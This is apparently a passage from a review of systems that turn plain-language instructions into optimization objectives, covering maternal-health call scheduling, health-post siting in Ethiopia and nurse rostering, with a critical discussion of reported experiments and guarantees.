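This result is reassuring about noise, but it compares the choice only with the best of the 20 candidates, which could all be poor. It also doesn't help much when the formula for a clause measures the wrong group, because α could then be close to zero.

### What the experiment found

Verma and colleagues tested the system on 2,100 simulated women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The women's age, income and education, and their listening habits without calls, came from ARMMAN's records. Because real calls were rare, the researchers simulated the effects of calls. They made three versions that differ in how strongly age and education influence the benefit of a call, and drew five samples from each, for 15 instances.

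The researchers also wrote the instructions, using a template. Each of the 12 two-part instructions combines two features, each with a high or low value, such as high age and low income. No health worker wrote an instruction or chose a welfare rule.

To measure success, the researchers defined "low" and "high" as the most extreme bracket, so "low income" means the lowest of seven income brackets and "high age" means 51 to 60. They compared these women's listening with what it would have been under the old objective. The table gives averages over the 180 combinations of instruction and instance.

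| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, single attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Social Choice Language Model, sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Social Choice Language Model, product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Social Choice Language Model, minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Social Choice Language Model, sum, with 1-to-5 ratings | 8.7% | −6.5% |

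With scores from simulation, the new system did much better than the old one under all three rules. Most of the advantage seems to come from measuring each clause separately, because it largely disappears when a language model rates the candidates instead. Generating candidates for an instance took about ten minutes per instruction on a laptop, and the main delay was the limit on requests to Gemini, not the simulations.

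The minimum rule is meant to protect whichever group does worse, but that group gained no more than under the sum rule, and the combined gain was only about half as large. A health worker who chose it out of concern for the worse-off group would, on average, have greatly reduced the combined gain without helping that group any more.

The results depend on how many women "low" and "high" cover. When Verma and colleagues counted the two most extreme brackets, the combined gain under the sum rule fell from 21.5% to 10.6%. With three brackets, it became a loss of 3.4%. The new system still beat the old one, which is why the researchers describe the trends as very similar, but a health worker who had the broader meaning in mind would see a loss. With three brackets, the minimum rule also protected the worse-off group better than the sum rule did, since that group lost 2.0% of its listening rather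 than 4.4%.

Group sizes probably explain much of this. In one published example, women aged 51 to 60 account for about 1% of all listening, and the lowest income bracket for about 15%. A small group can gain a lot from a few extra calls. The three lowest income brackets together account for about 85%, so giving them priority would mean giving priority to nearly everyone, which no optimizer can do.

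### Side effects on women outside the instruction

The Social Choice Language Model lets a user add a clause such as "do not change the utility distribution" for a feature, where utility means weeks of listening. The adjudicator then compares how listening is spread across that feature's brackets under each candidate objective and the old one. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Effort is the share of listening moved times the number of brackets it moves, so moving 10% of all listening by two brackets takes an effort of 0.2.

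In a second experiment, the researchers used the 12 two-part instructions and six single-priority ones, and also asked for no shift in any feature the instruction didn't mention. They added this request to the Decision-Language Model's prompt. For the new system, they scored it as a separate clause and used the sum rule.

| Method | Change for the prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
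| Decision-Language Model, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Decision-Language Model, asked in words to avoid side effects | −0.25% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, side effects scored | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Adding a plain-language request to avoid side effects eliminated the earlier system's gain and barely reduced the shift. A model newer than Gemini Pro might handle the request better. But a user who added it would have had good reason to think it was helping, and could not have told from the wording that it wasn't.

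Scoring the side effects cut the shift by about two-thirds, and the gain for the prioritized groups rose slightly. The rise could be chance, or it could be real, because the extra clause can catch formulas that mistranslate the instruction. For example, a formula that rewards a level of schooling when the instruction was about age would change the spread of listening by education, and so lose points.

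Protecting other groups also involves hidden choices. For these clauses, Verma and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst candidate in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. If all 20 candidates have nearly the same side effects, rescaling stretches the small differences between them to fill the whole range, and these can outweigh a real difference in how well the candidates serve the prioritized groups. The measure also penalizes every shift, including those a health worker might welcome. For example, a priority for low incomes will usually move calls towards less educated women, because poorer women tend to have less schooling.

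Favouring some groups also reduces total listening, because the calls no longer go where they do the most good. With priorities only, the total fell by 6.2% under the Decision-Language Model and 5.4% under the Social Choice Language Model. Adding a clause to maximize the total limited the loss to 3.9%, but the prioritized groups' gain fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. With clauses for both side effects and the total, the loss was about the same and the gain was 11.5%. The user has to know these clauses are available and ask for them.

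### VORTEX: adding to an existing objective

Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, protect the total in a different way. They argue that an organization's objective may reflect years of consultation and experience, and that a system which replaces it with a new formula gives no assurance of continued good performance. Their method keeps the old objective and adds a term derived from the user's words. The optimizer then maximizes the expected total, over all weeks and all women, of

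R_base(s, a) + R_h(z)

R_base is the existing reward, which can depend on a woman's state s and whether she gets a call (a = 1) or not (a = 0). R_h is a bonus or penalty that a language model assigns based on her features z, such as age and income.

The bonus as printed doesn't depend on whether a woman gets a call. The formula for midday calls in the previous section has the same flaw. *VORTEX* (2025), a longer version of the paper, makes clear that the bonus applies only in weeks when she gets a call, so the added term is R_h(z) × a.

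The term therefore rewards calling, whereas the Decision-Language Model's formulas normally reward listening. Suppose each call to a low-income woman earns a bonus worth 16 points. Asha's call then counts as 21, Bina's as 26, Chitra's as 30 and Divya's as 25, so Bina and Chitra get the calls, as they did with the fourfold weight. But a large bonus can send calls to women they don't help. A low-income woman who would listen just as much without a call would count as 16 with the bonus, but as zero with the fourfold weight.

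In each round of VORTEX, the language model proposes the bonuses, an unmodified solver finds a calling policy, and a simulation measures the total reward and each group's share of the calls. The software turns the changes since the last round into a sentence, such as "reward decreased slightly (-1.7), but coverage improved (+5.5%)", and adds it to the next prompt with suggestions for adjusting the bonuses.

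Xiong and Tambe simulated 800 mothers in eight equal groups, defined by high or low income, education and age. The planner could call 400 of them each week, so calls were far less scarce than at ARMMAN. The researchers wrote the instructions and set the probabilities that calls would work. Low-income women received 22% of the calls under the old objective and 75% under an instruction to "slightly prefer" them. The method moved calls to the intended group, but by much more than most people would take "slightly" to mean.

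As expected, total reward fell with all six preferences the researchers tried. VORTEX kept the total high over five rounds of favouring low-income women and steadily raised those women's share of the calls. Under the Decision-Language Model, the total and the share both swung widely.

According to Xiong and Tambe, users can steer decisions this way without specifying trade-off weights. But in the longer version, the researchers prompt the language model to move the favoured group "towards a 50% target" and to keep bonuses small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02. They chose these numbers themselves, and the numbers serve much the same purpose as a weight. The 75% for low-income women was also far above the target.

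The longer version includes the record of a run favouring older women. Their share rose from 47.6% to 53.3% in the first round, which reduced total reward by less than 1%. The automatic feedback contained both a statement that the 50% target had been achieved and a recommendation for a larger bonus to reach 50%. The language model left the bonuses unchanged, so the bad advice did no harm in that round.

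### What the Pareto guarantee requires

Xiong and Tambe prove that, under several conditions, VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal balance between total reward and the user's preference. The solver must find the best policy for each set of bonuses, which the Whittle index doesn't guarantee. The penalty for missing the desired group shares must also be convex, which roughly means that it grows at a steady or increasing rate as the shares move further from the target. Common measures of this penalty are convex.

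The proof also assumes that the language model follows one fixed, unstated trade-off weight. The written feedback must, on average, point towards better bonuses, with limited error. Xiong and Tambe call this the most critical assumption. They argue that comparing one round with the next makes it plausible, but the record of the run shows that the feedback can be wrong. The longer proof also needs the adjustments to shrink over time at a suitable rate, but nothing in the prompt makes a language model shrink them.

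Finally, the longer proof assumes that the problem as a whole is convex. Without convexity, a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal options. Suppose the only options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals, and the optimizer can't alternate between them. The (4, 4) option is Pareto-optimal because each of the others is worse on one goal. But no weighted sum will choose it, because it averages 4 whatever the weights, while at least one of the others averages 5 or more.

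Even where the guarantee holds, it does little to ensure fairness. A policy that gives every call to one group can be Pareto-optimal, as (10, 0) is here. The guarantee rules out wasteful policies but doesn't determine which efficient one the user gets. In one of Xiong and Tambe's figures, two runs from the same starting point reached different balances, one with a higher total and the other closer to the preference.

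### Security patrols

The same conflicts arise when an optimizer assigns guards. Verma and colleagues suggest extending their approach to security games, mathematical models in which a defender spreads limited protection over many targets and an attacker looks for a weak point. ARMOR, a system for scheduling security at Los Angeles airport, had a basic screen for adjusting how much each outcome counted. In an example they did not test, Verma and colleagues imagine a user instead typing "prioritize slightly more air marshals on routes to Tokyo and Paris". Those marshals would have to come from other routes, and unlike a mother waiting for a call, an attacker may exploit the change.

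Xiong and Tambe simulated patrols against poachers in a park with 400 areas and enough rangers to patrol 100 of them each week. Their base reward gives 0.9 points for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk, however many animals live there, so an instruction to favour areas with many animals would add something the objective lacks. But each area's risk depends only on its own state and whether rangers patrol it, so the simulated poachers never move to an area because the rangers have left it. The experiment therefore can't show this movement, which is one of the most likely side effects of such an instruction.

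### Who picks the rule

In the Social Choice Language Model, the user picks the welfare rule. A health worker would have to choose between sum, product and minimum, and that choice could determine whether Asha or Divya gets a call. Verma and colleagues write that the system could easily be extended to combine instructions from several users, but the instructions would still come from users of the software rather than from the mothers.

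People have opinions about such compromises, at least when they can see the results. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to choose between three proposals from an imaginary health department, each affecting three equally large groups. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The uneven proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the even one has a much larger product. When the largest sum and the largest product belonged to different proposals and participants saw charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product and no more than 18% matched the sum. Participants also preferred the proposal with the largest product to the one with the largest minimum.

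When the sum and the product favour the same proposal, people picked it in 64% to 76% of answers with charts, but in only 42% (56 of 132) without them, where guessing would give 33%. *Balancing Act* does not test whether health workers can choose between rules, but this result suggests that they should not have to do so from a list of scores.

Choosing between outcomes is also easier than choosing a rule and predicting what it will do. Moore and colleagues' participants never had to say whether they wanted a sum or a product, and the team doesn't think they were multiplying in their heads. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021), an experiment on how to divide public money between projects, participants' choices were generally consistent under the sum rule but inconsistent under the product rule. The researchers thought this was partly because the product was harder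 to understand.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets decision-makers avoid choosing p. A small change in p can produce a very different policy, so the method computes a short list of policies, called a portfolio. For every p from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the portfolio must achieve at least a fraction α of the best possible result. In the earlier table, the even candidate would be a sufficient portfolio by itself for α = 0.8, because it gets 4 out of a possible 5 under the sum and is the best choice under the other two rules. The lopsided candidate would not be sufficient, because it gets only 1 out of a possible 4 under the minimum.

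For a health programme like ARMMAN's, Kim and colleagues found a portfolio of three policies and charted how each would affect women of different ages and levels of education. Staff could compare the three sets of consequences without knowing what a p-mean is. The portfolio guarantees only 60% of the best result under any rule, so a health worker with a firm view about fairness might find none of the three policies a good fit. Someone also has to decide which groups the charts show.

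## Choosing which health posts to upgrade in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's rural health posts are small clinics that mostly provide preventive care, such as vaccinations and family planning. The Ministry of Health wants more than 2,000 comprehensive health posts, where women can also give birth and patients can get treatment for chronic illnesses. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of each at $300,000 to $400,000, before staff and equipment. The ministry has 260 in operation and 183 under construction, so most of the locations are still undecided. A badly placed building is much harder to correct than a bad list of phone calls, since a health worker who gets a bad list can change her instruction the following week.

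The ministry's roadmap treats health posts more than 10 km from the nearest health centre, the next level up, as candidates for upgrading. Hierink, Oladeji and colleagues (2023) found in *A geospatial analysis of accessibility and availability* that 70% of health posts in the Somali region of eastern Ethiopia meet this criterion. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* that expert judgment and negotiation still dominate the choice among candidates. Officials consider factors such as terrain and local politics, and they express their criteria in words.

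The researchers' objective is coverage, the number of people who can walk to a suitable facility within two hours. They divide a region into squares of 1 km by 1 km, estimate the population of each, and use a map of the terrain to calculate walking times. For a set of sites S, coverage is

f(S) = sum of the populations of all squares within two hours' walk of a site in S

A person who can reach two posts counts only once.

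Even the number of Ethiopians who live near a health facility is uncertain. *Effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on health service utilization* reports that the share within two hours' walk of one rose from 51% in 2001 to 98% in 2016 by the official measure, which includes basic health posts. But Hendrix, Warkaye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated travel time and staffing constraints*, used satellite-based population maps and estimated that about 18% had no public facility within two hours' walk.

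### Planning for coverage alone

Finding the best set of sites would take too much computation, so both research teams use a greedy algorithm. It repeatedly picks the site that reaches the most people not yet covered, until the budget runs out. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Choo and colleagues, whose team includes officials from the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute, built a planning tool called HARP on this method. It lets a region set a target share of new posts for each district, such as a larger share for districts where many women give birth at home without trained help. When the researchers planned for coverage alone, at least one district with a target got no post. Plans with targets came closer to the intended shares, and the researchers consider the loss in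 coverage small.

HARP can also start from a planner's own list of sites. It builds several plans, each keeping a different number of the planner's sites and choosing the rest greedily, and returns the one that covers the most people. The planner's full list and the purely greedy plan are among these plans, so the result never covers fewer people than either. In an example with three posts, the planner's list reaches 60 people and the greedy plan reaches 62. A plan that keeps one of the planner's sites and chooses the other two greedily reaches 67, the most possible.

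The researchers then compared the tool's choices with the comprehensive posts that planners had built in the Afar, Benishangul Gumuz and Somali regions. Greedy plans with the same number of posts consistently covered more people. In 25 of roughly 120 districts, a mixture of the planners' sites and greedy choices did better than either alone. In one of these districts, the mixture covered about 2% more people than the greedy plan and 20% more than the planners' sites.

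The planners did poorly by this measure, but they may have had good reasons that it leaves out. HARP keeps a planner's site only if it raises coverage. If an official had deliberately chosen a smaller community with worse health, HARP would tend to replace it with a larger one.

### Adding advice in words

Trabelsi and colleagues designed LEG ("Large language model and Extended Greedy") to follow advice even when this reduces coverage. LEG begins with a greedy plan and counts the posts in each district. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives these counts, the district populations, the existing coverage and a list of advice sentences. It then moves one or two posts between districts to fit the advice better. The model sets only the number of posts in each district, and an algorithm picks the exact sites.

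This algorithm, called guided greedy, compares two sites for each post, the best one anywhere and the best one in a district where the language model's plan still has posts to place. Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, determine which it picks. α is the share of posts for which the algorithm protects coverage by accepting the plan's site only if that site reaches at least β times as many new people as the best site anywhere. For the remaining posts, it follows the plan.

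In the researchers' example, the language model proposes putting all three posts in district 1, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5. The best site anywhere is in district 2 and would reach 10 people, while the best in district 1 would reach 4. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the first post goes to district 2. A quarter of three posts, rounded up, is one, so coverage isn't protected after that. The other two posts go to district 1 and reach 4 and 3 people, although a site in district 2 would have reached 8.

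The software then calculates how coverage and the district counts have changed since the previous round. The language model comments on the changes and makes suggestions, and both become part of the next prompt. VORTEX has a similar loop, but its model sets numerical bonuses. In LEG the model edits the plan directly, so nobody has to turn the advice into a reward function. Officials can also check the result more easily, because it is a list of how many posts each district would get, which they can read without understanding reward functions.

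The written comments can be wrong, however. In a published example, the language model's comment listed the new plan's increase from 12 to 14 districts as a sign of better coverage. But coverage is a count of people, and spreading posts over more districts can lower it. The prompt for these comments includes the actual change in coverage.

### The guaranteed minimum

Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan achieves at least a share 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. With a budget of 20 posts, the best available site must close at least one-twentieth of the remaining gap between the plan's coverage and the best possible, because the 20 sites of the best plan could together close all of it. If β = 1, each protected choice therefore leaves at most 95% of the gap. With α = 0.5, ten choices are protected, and together they leave at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original gap,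 so the plan achieves at least 40% of the best possible coverage. The general formula gives 39%, a slightly weaker guarantee that holds for any number of posts.

| α | β | Guaranteed share of the best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0 | any value | 0% |

Actual coverage will usually be much higher, because the proof leaves out the people whom the unprotected posts reach. When α = β = 1, the formula gives the usual guarantee for the greedy algorithm, and leaving any room for advice lowers that guarantee.

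The researchers used the settings in the last row, α = 0 and β = 1, in their first experiment. They report that both versions of the method consistently satisfied the guarantee. But the guarantee was zero, so even a plan that built nothing would have satisfied it.

All the published experiments used β = 1, so they don't show how well a lower β works. For β = 1, the researchers replaced the guided greedy step with a shortcut. The software first places the protected posts greedily, then prompts the language model to give each district at least as many posts as it received in that step. The model's plans sometimes fell below these minimums, especially when the minimums were large, so the researchers let the software prompt it again. The guarantee therefore depends on the software rejecting plans that violate the minimums.

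### Results in three regions

The experiments covered the same three regions as the comparison with planners' sites. The researchers repeated them five times and published the results as charts.

The first experiment compared two kinds of feedback. In one version, the language model wrote a comment between rounds. In the other, it received the changes in coverage and district counts directly, without a comment. Written comments led to notably better agreement with the advice in all three regions, most of all in Benishangul Gumuz, but the other version achieved slightly higher coverage. In two of the regions, the researchers also tried including comments from three earlier rounds instead of one, which made little difference.

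In another experiment, the researchers varied α. Higher values generally increased coverage and reduced agreement with the advice, as the design would suggest. Afar was a partial exception, and the researchers conclude that raising α from 0 to 0.25 had little effect on coverage there.

Coverage fell in every region as agreement with the advice rose. Trabelsi and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that a human expert knows things the coverage count leaves out. For example, an expert might give priority to districts with poor health, even if fewer people overall would then live near a post.

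The count probably leaves out important facts. It treats everyone within two hours' walk as covered, whether or not the post has a midwife. Hierink and colleagues found that no health centre in the Somali region had enough staff by national standards. Hendrix and colleagues concluded that staffing and travel time both limit access to care, and in their figures the average health post in Afar has 1.8 workers. About 85% of the Somali region's people are pastoralists, most of them nomadic, so a fixed population map may show them in the wrong place for much of the year. A local official might know where herders spend the dry season, or which district has failed to recruit a midwife.

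The researchers' own example is less convincing, because advice in words is most valuable for knowledge that no dataset contains, and data can show poor health in a district. HARP's targets already favour districts with many home births or little postnatal care, using figures that anyone with access to the data can check.

### Gemini as adviser and judge

No official wrote the advice used in the experiments, so it contained no such local knowledge. The researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write 20 sentences on where to put 20 facilities. It was to write five for each of four imaginary experts and include contradictions and different points of view. One sentence was a request for at least three facilities in every zone, a group of districts. The plans gave up coverage to follow this advice. The researchers' defence of lower coverage depends on what human experts know, so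 it doesn't apply to these results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the program that scored how well each plan followed the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program received only the number of posts in each district, not their locations within it. It could check whether every zone had three facilities, but it couldn't have checked whether a plan followed advice to avoid a valley that floods.

How the program handles contradictions is also a choice about whose wishes count. It scores each sentence separately, with partial credit, and adds up the scores. Like the sum rule for calls to mothers, the total does not reflect how evenly the experts are satisfied. If one expert wants six posts in a district and another wants none, a plan with three posts can score the same as a plan with six, though the officials would probably see the first as a compromise and the second as a defeat for one of them.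 In a real ministry, some officials' advice would also carry more authority than others'.

Another problem is that Gemini models wrote the advice, interpreted it and judged the result. Related models may interpret an ambiguous sentence in the same way, which would raise the scores without bringing the plans any closer to what a person would mean by it.

The test shows that the method can move a plan towards a set of written, partly conflicting requests, at least as another language model interprets them. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is also useful, because both received the same kind of automatic scoring. But the scores can't show whether Ethiopian officials would recognize their advice in the plan. Trabelsi and colleagues describe the scoring program as a stand-in for human evaluation, but report no comparison between its scores and anyone's judgment.

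Choo and colleagues knew what real planners chose but not why. The LEG experiments included reasons, but no planners took part. In a better test, officials would write down their criteria and then judge several plans without knowing which method produced each one.

### A minimum as a safeguard

A guaranteed minimum for coverage is attractive because it holds even if an official words a request badly, the language model misreads it, or someone writes advice to benefit their home district. No advice can push coverage below the minimum, whereas in VORTEX a large enough bonus can outweigh the existing objective.

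LEG guarantees only a low minimum, though. If the best plan would reach 500,000 people, LEG with α = 0.5 and β = 1 guarantees only about 197,000. Software can calculate any plan's coverage before construction starts, so planners could set a stricter limit directly, such as rejecting any plan that reaches fewer than 90% as many people as the greedy plan. The greedy plan would reach at least 316,000 people in this case, so the minimum would be at least 284,000.

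The minimum can apply to all coverage or only to new coverage, and the difference matters where existing coverage is high. In Sidama, a fourth region that Choo and colleagues studied, existing facilities already reach a large share of the population, so a region like it could meet a modest minimum for total coverage without building anything. The HARP team avoided this problem by subtracting existing coverage when comparing the costs of different district targets.

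A minimum for total coverage does little for small groups. Advice to build nothing in a thinly populated district would probably still meet the minimum, because so few people live there. HARP's district targets would protect that district better. A minimum also depends on the population map, and Hendrix and colleagues note that maps of this kind tend to overestimate sparsely populated areas and underestimate dense ones. If the map puts people in the wrong place, a strict minimum will direct upgrades there even when an official knows the map is wrong.

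Trabelsi and colleagues chose α and β themselves in the experiments, but they intend Ethiopian stakeholders to set them. They expect regions to choose different values depending on how much influence they want their planners to keep. α is fairly easy to explain as the share of posts for which coverage is protected. But an official who both writes the advice and sets α can set it to zero, and the minimum then offers no protection against that official's mistakes or favouritism. The national ministry could set α while regional officials write the advice, though this would take some power away from the regions. In either case, the villagers who will use these posts have no direct say.

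Neither team reports that officials have used its tool to choose a site. Choo and colleagues call their findings a proof of concept rather than official policy recommendations. The ministry's early decisions relied on AccessMod, the World Health Organization's software for mapping travel times to health care. Hierink and colleagues also used it to prepare a printed report for each of the Somali region's 99 districts. They shared the reports with all the region's health facilities to help plan outreach and upgrades.

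## Head nurses and ward rosters: turning "if possible" into a number

A ward roster lists who works each shift over the coming weeks. Some of its requirements are hard rules, such as a limit on how many days in a row a nurse may work. Others are soft, such as a nurse's wish for a free Saturday. A head nurse also considers many things she has never had to write down. Rosters are a good test of plain-language instructions because she makes a new one every few weeks, and she and her staff soon find out what is wrong with it.

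### A year of drafts at a Japanese hospital

The University of Yamanashi Hospital has about 760 nurses in 19 wards, and its head nurses have traditionally made the rosters by hand. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that drafts rosters for them. Each roster covers four weeks for a ward of 15 to 40 nurses. It gives each nurse one of eight work shifts or a day off every day, so a roster for 30 nurses has 840 entries.

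The researchers wrote the specification using rules that came from the head nurses. They first showed the head nurses a standard model for Japanese hospitals, then added and removed rules in response to their comments. Next they concentrated on obstetrics and gynaecology, where the requirements are especially strict. Every four weeks for about a year, the software drafted a roster, the head nurse pointed out whatever was unacceptable or looked unnatural, and the researchers revised the model. Head nurses could state many of their rules at the start, but others came out only when they saw a draft that broke them.

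The model now has ten kinds of hard constraints and nine kinds of soft constraints. The hard constraints include the number of workdays per nurse and the number of nurses needed from each experience group. The soft constraints include giving a novice the same shifts as her mentor and avoiding a single workday between days off. Wards also have their own rules. Intensive care, for example, allows six workdays in a row, but only five for new hires.

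The model ranks its soft constraints instead of weighting them, and the order varies by ward. The optimizer first minimizes the penalty for the top-ranked constraints, then does the same for each lower rank without worsening the ranks above it. This is called a lexicographic objective, after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. With a ranking, the head nurse doesn't have to choose weights, and the approach also suits tasks such as finding a meeting time. The model still uses some numbers, because the penalty for falling short of a desirable limit is the square of the shortfall. One shift that is two nurses short has a penalty of 4, while two shifts that are each one nurse short have a total penalty of 2.

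Nabeshima and colleagues concluded that their model would always be incomplete. Their program therefore lets a head nurse change shifts in a web browser, lock the parts she likes, clear others and run the optimizer again. It is designed to change as little of the rest of the roster as possible, because she has to check every change and perhaps discuss it with a nurse. Her corrections fix only that roster, and the model stays the same until someone rewrites the rule behind the mistake.

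Six wards are trying out the system. Head nurses reported less work, and nurses found it easier to ask for leave because they no longer worried about the trouble it would cause. Although head nurses had checked the drafts, most complaints were about requirements the model lacked. Some nurses wanted to avoid particularly demanding shift patterns, and others wanted a fairer spread of night shifts and consecutive days off. The researchers then added constraints that place rest days next to requested leave and even out the workload. The feedback consists of comments rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how much time the system saves.

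### What a human go-between does

The researchers at Yamanashi were doing work that a professional modeller usually does. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people in the United States who build optimization models in fields including healthcare, logistics, manufacturing and education. Their projects had six stages: working out the problem, preparing data, formulating the model, programming it, checking it and putting it into use. The modellers often had to return to an earlier stage.

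Clients' first descriptions were often vague and sometimes contradictory. The modellers clarified them through meetings, emails, documents and site visits, and some wrote a description of the problem in ordinary language before doing any mathematics. One said that clients respond best to specific questions, and compared the process to a flywheel, in which each proposed solution leads back to the question "what's really your goal?" Another asked clients early how they would measure success, and noted that some problems that look like optimization only need a change in how the business works.

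Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 modellers, six of them doctoral students, but no clients, who might have described the same meetings differently. Still, the modellers' accounts agree with the experience at Yamanashi that much of the modeller's work is finding out what the client has not said.

Suppose a head nurse types: "Put enough people on nights, give Yuki Saturday off, which she strongly prefers, and keep the new nurses off nights if possible." A modeller would ask how many people are enough, what the head nurse would give up for Yuki's Saturday, and what should happen if the ward can't cover the nights without new nurses. Software that doesn't ask can fail in three ways:

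- It can make up the missing number of night nurses.
- It can give "strongly" the wrong weight.
- It can turn "if possible" into a ban.

### Whether clear rules survive translation

Language models can miss rules even when the rules are complete and clearly worded. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested 13 language models on 1,132 scheduling problems, including 149 nurse rosters. They used templates to put published problems into words, so every description contained all the rules and numbers. In the main test, the models had to write the schedules themselves, without a solver. A schedule passed if it broke no hard rule.

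GPT-5.5, the best model on the nurse rosters, passed 125 of 149 when the wording was plain. It passed 117 when the researchers also reordered the rules, rephrased them and moved the problem to a setting such as a shop or a warehouse. All 13 models averaged about 45% on that harder version. Across all the types of scheduling problem, changing only the order of the rules altered the number of violations by more than chance would explain for five of the 13 models, though not for GPT-5.5. A head nurse using one of the weaker models might get a better or worse roster depending on which rule she mentioned first.

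A model can understand every rule and still fail this test, because it must also find a roster that satisfies them all. In a smaller test, which they call exploratory, Sharma and Sharma had nine of the models write code for a solver. This helped a lot with scheduling jobs on machines, where GPT-5.4 went from passing none to passing all, but on the nurse rosters the nine models' average pass rate fell from about 40% to about 13%. A solver doesn't break rules that the code states correctly, so these failures point to missing rules, misstated rules or programs that didn't run. The strongest models, including GPT-5.5, were not in the solver test.

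### Numbers nobody gave

*SAILOR* deals with numbers missing from a user's description of a problem, such as how many nurses are enough. A language model first turns the description into solver code. The software then marks as guesses any numbers in the code that the user did not supply, prompts the user for those values, and solves the problem again with the answers.

The researchers tested this on 1,723 problems from seven collections. They replaced the numbers that mattered most with phrases such as "some quantity", so a factory with 50 skilled workers became one with "some quantity" of them. An answer counted as exact if the best objective value was within 0.01% of the stored one. Depending on the collection, the system gave exact answers for 5.6% to 34.2% of the problems without asking questions, and for 27.0% to 87.6% when it could ask them. It asked between 1.4 and 5.7 questions per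 problem on average.

The questions clearly helped, but the simulated user always knew the answer, and it gave the exact number even when the software asked only whether the number was above some threshold. A head nurse might instead say "two, or three at weekends". The software also tried to ask first about the numbers that most affected the solution, but this made almost no difference to the average.

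The quality of the original translation mattered far more. On one collection, switching to a weaker language model cut the share of exact answers from 87.6% to 44.4%. On the hardest collection, the system was right only 46.0% of the time even when nothing was hidden. Asking for numbers can't fix an optimization model with the wrong structure, such as one that bans new nurses from night shifts when the head nurse only wanted to avoid assigning them there.

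The method suits facts that the user knows or can look up, such as how many people a night shift needs. But the description also omits the penalty for refusing a request. If the translator gave "strongly prefers" a weight of 3 and the software asked the head nurse whether that was right, she would have no way of knowing. She could more easily answer a question about the consequences, such as whether she would disappoint three of Yuki's colleagues to give Yuki her Saturday.

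### How strong is "strongly"?

Suppose only two rosters satisfy all the hard rules. In one, Yuki works on Saturday. In the other she has the day off, but two colleagues lose shifts they "prefer" and a third loses one she "slightly prefers". Let "slightly prefers" have a weight of 1 and "prefers" a weight of 2.

| Roster | Requests refused | Penalty if "strongly prefers" is 3 | Penalty if "strongly prefers" is 10 |
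|---|---|---|---|
| Yuki works on Saturday | One strong | 3 | 10 |
| Yuki has Saturday off | Two ordinary, one slight | 5 | 5 |

The best roster has Yuki working if the weight is 3, but at a weight of 10 she gets her day off and three colleagues are disappointed. The choice changes at a weight of 5. Both sets of weights put the three phrases in the right order, so getting the order right isn't enough. The head nurse would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because either roster would look normal.

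Ranking the requests instead of weighting them avoids choosing between 3 and 10, but it amounts to setting an extreme weight. If strong preferences rank above all others, Yuki gets Saturday off even if that disappoints 20 colleagues.

The effect of a weight also depends on what else is in the objective. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who works 8-hour shifts and must work at least 16 hours a week. She strongly prefers to work on Monday and Tuesday, with a weight of 3 for each day, and slightly prefers to work on Thursday, with a weight of 1. Her manager wants her to work as few hours as possible, so the objective adds her hours to the penalties. Alice gets Monday and Tuesday but not Thursday, because a third shift would add 8 to the objective and remove a penalty of only 1.

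Even her strong preferences count for less than a shift. She gets Monday and Tuesday only because her contract requires two shifts anyway. If "strongly prefers" had a weight of 10, one strong preference would justify an extra shift. With ranked preferences, she would work all three days, because hours would matter only for choosing between rosters that satisfied her equally well.

Goel and colleagues tested whether software can recover suitable weights from words. They used 15 published nurse-rostering problems in which each request has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and replaced these numbers with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers". The original problems also set a penalty of 100 for each missing nurse and 1 for each surplus nurse. The researchers replaced these penalties with a description of understaffing as "far more serious". The system had to choose its own weights, and the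 researchers then scored its rosters with the original ones.

In their own method, ASTOR, a language model fills in a structured outline of the problem, with separate places for hard constraints, soft constraints and priorities. An ordinary program then converts the outline into solver code, always in the same way. The researchers compared it with five other methods, all using the same language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also ran a version with the original weights available. The table gives the number of problems, out of 15, for which each method found a roster with the lowest possible penalty.

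| Method | Weights inferred from words | Weights supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the roster itself | 0 | 0 |
| Language model writes solver code | 9 | 14 |
| The same, reasoning step by step first | 9 | 13 |
| ORThought, which can repair its code | 8 | 13 |
| Chain-of-Experts, a team of language-model agents | 7 | 13 |
| ASTOR | 8 | 12 |

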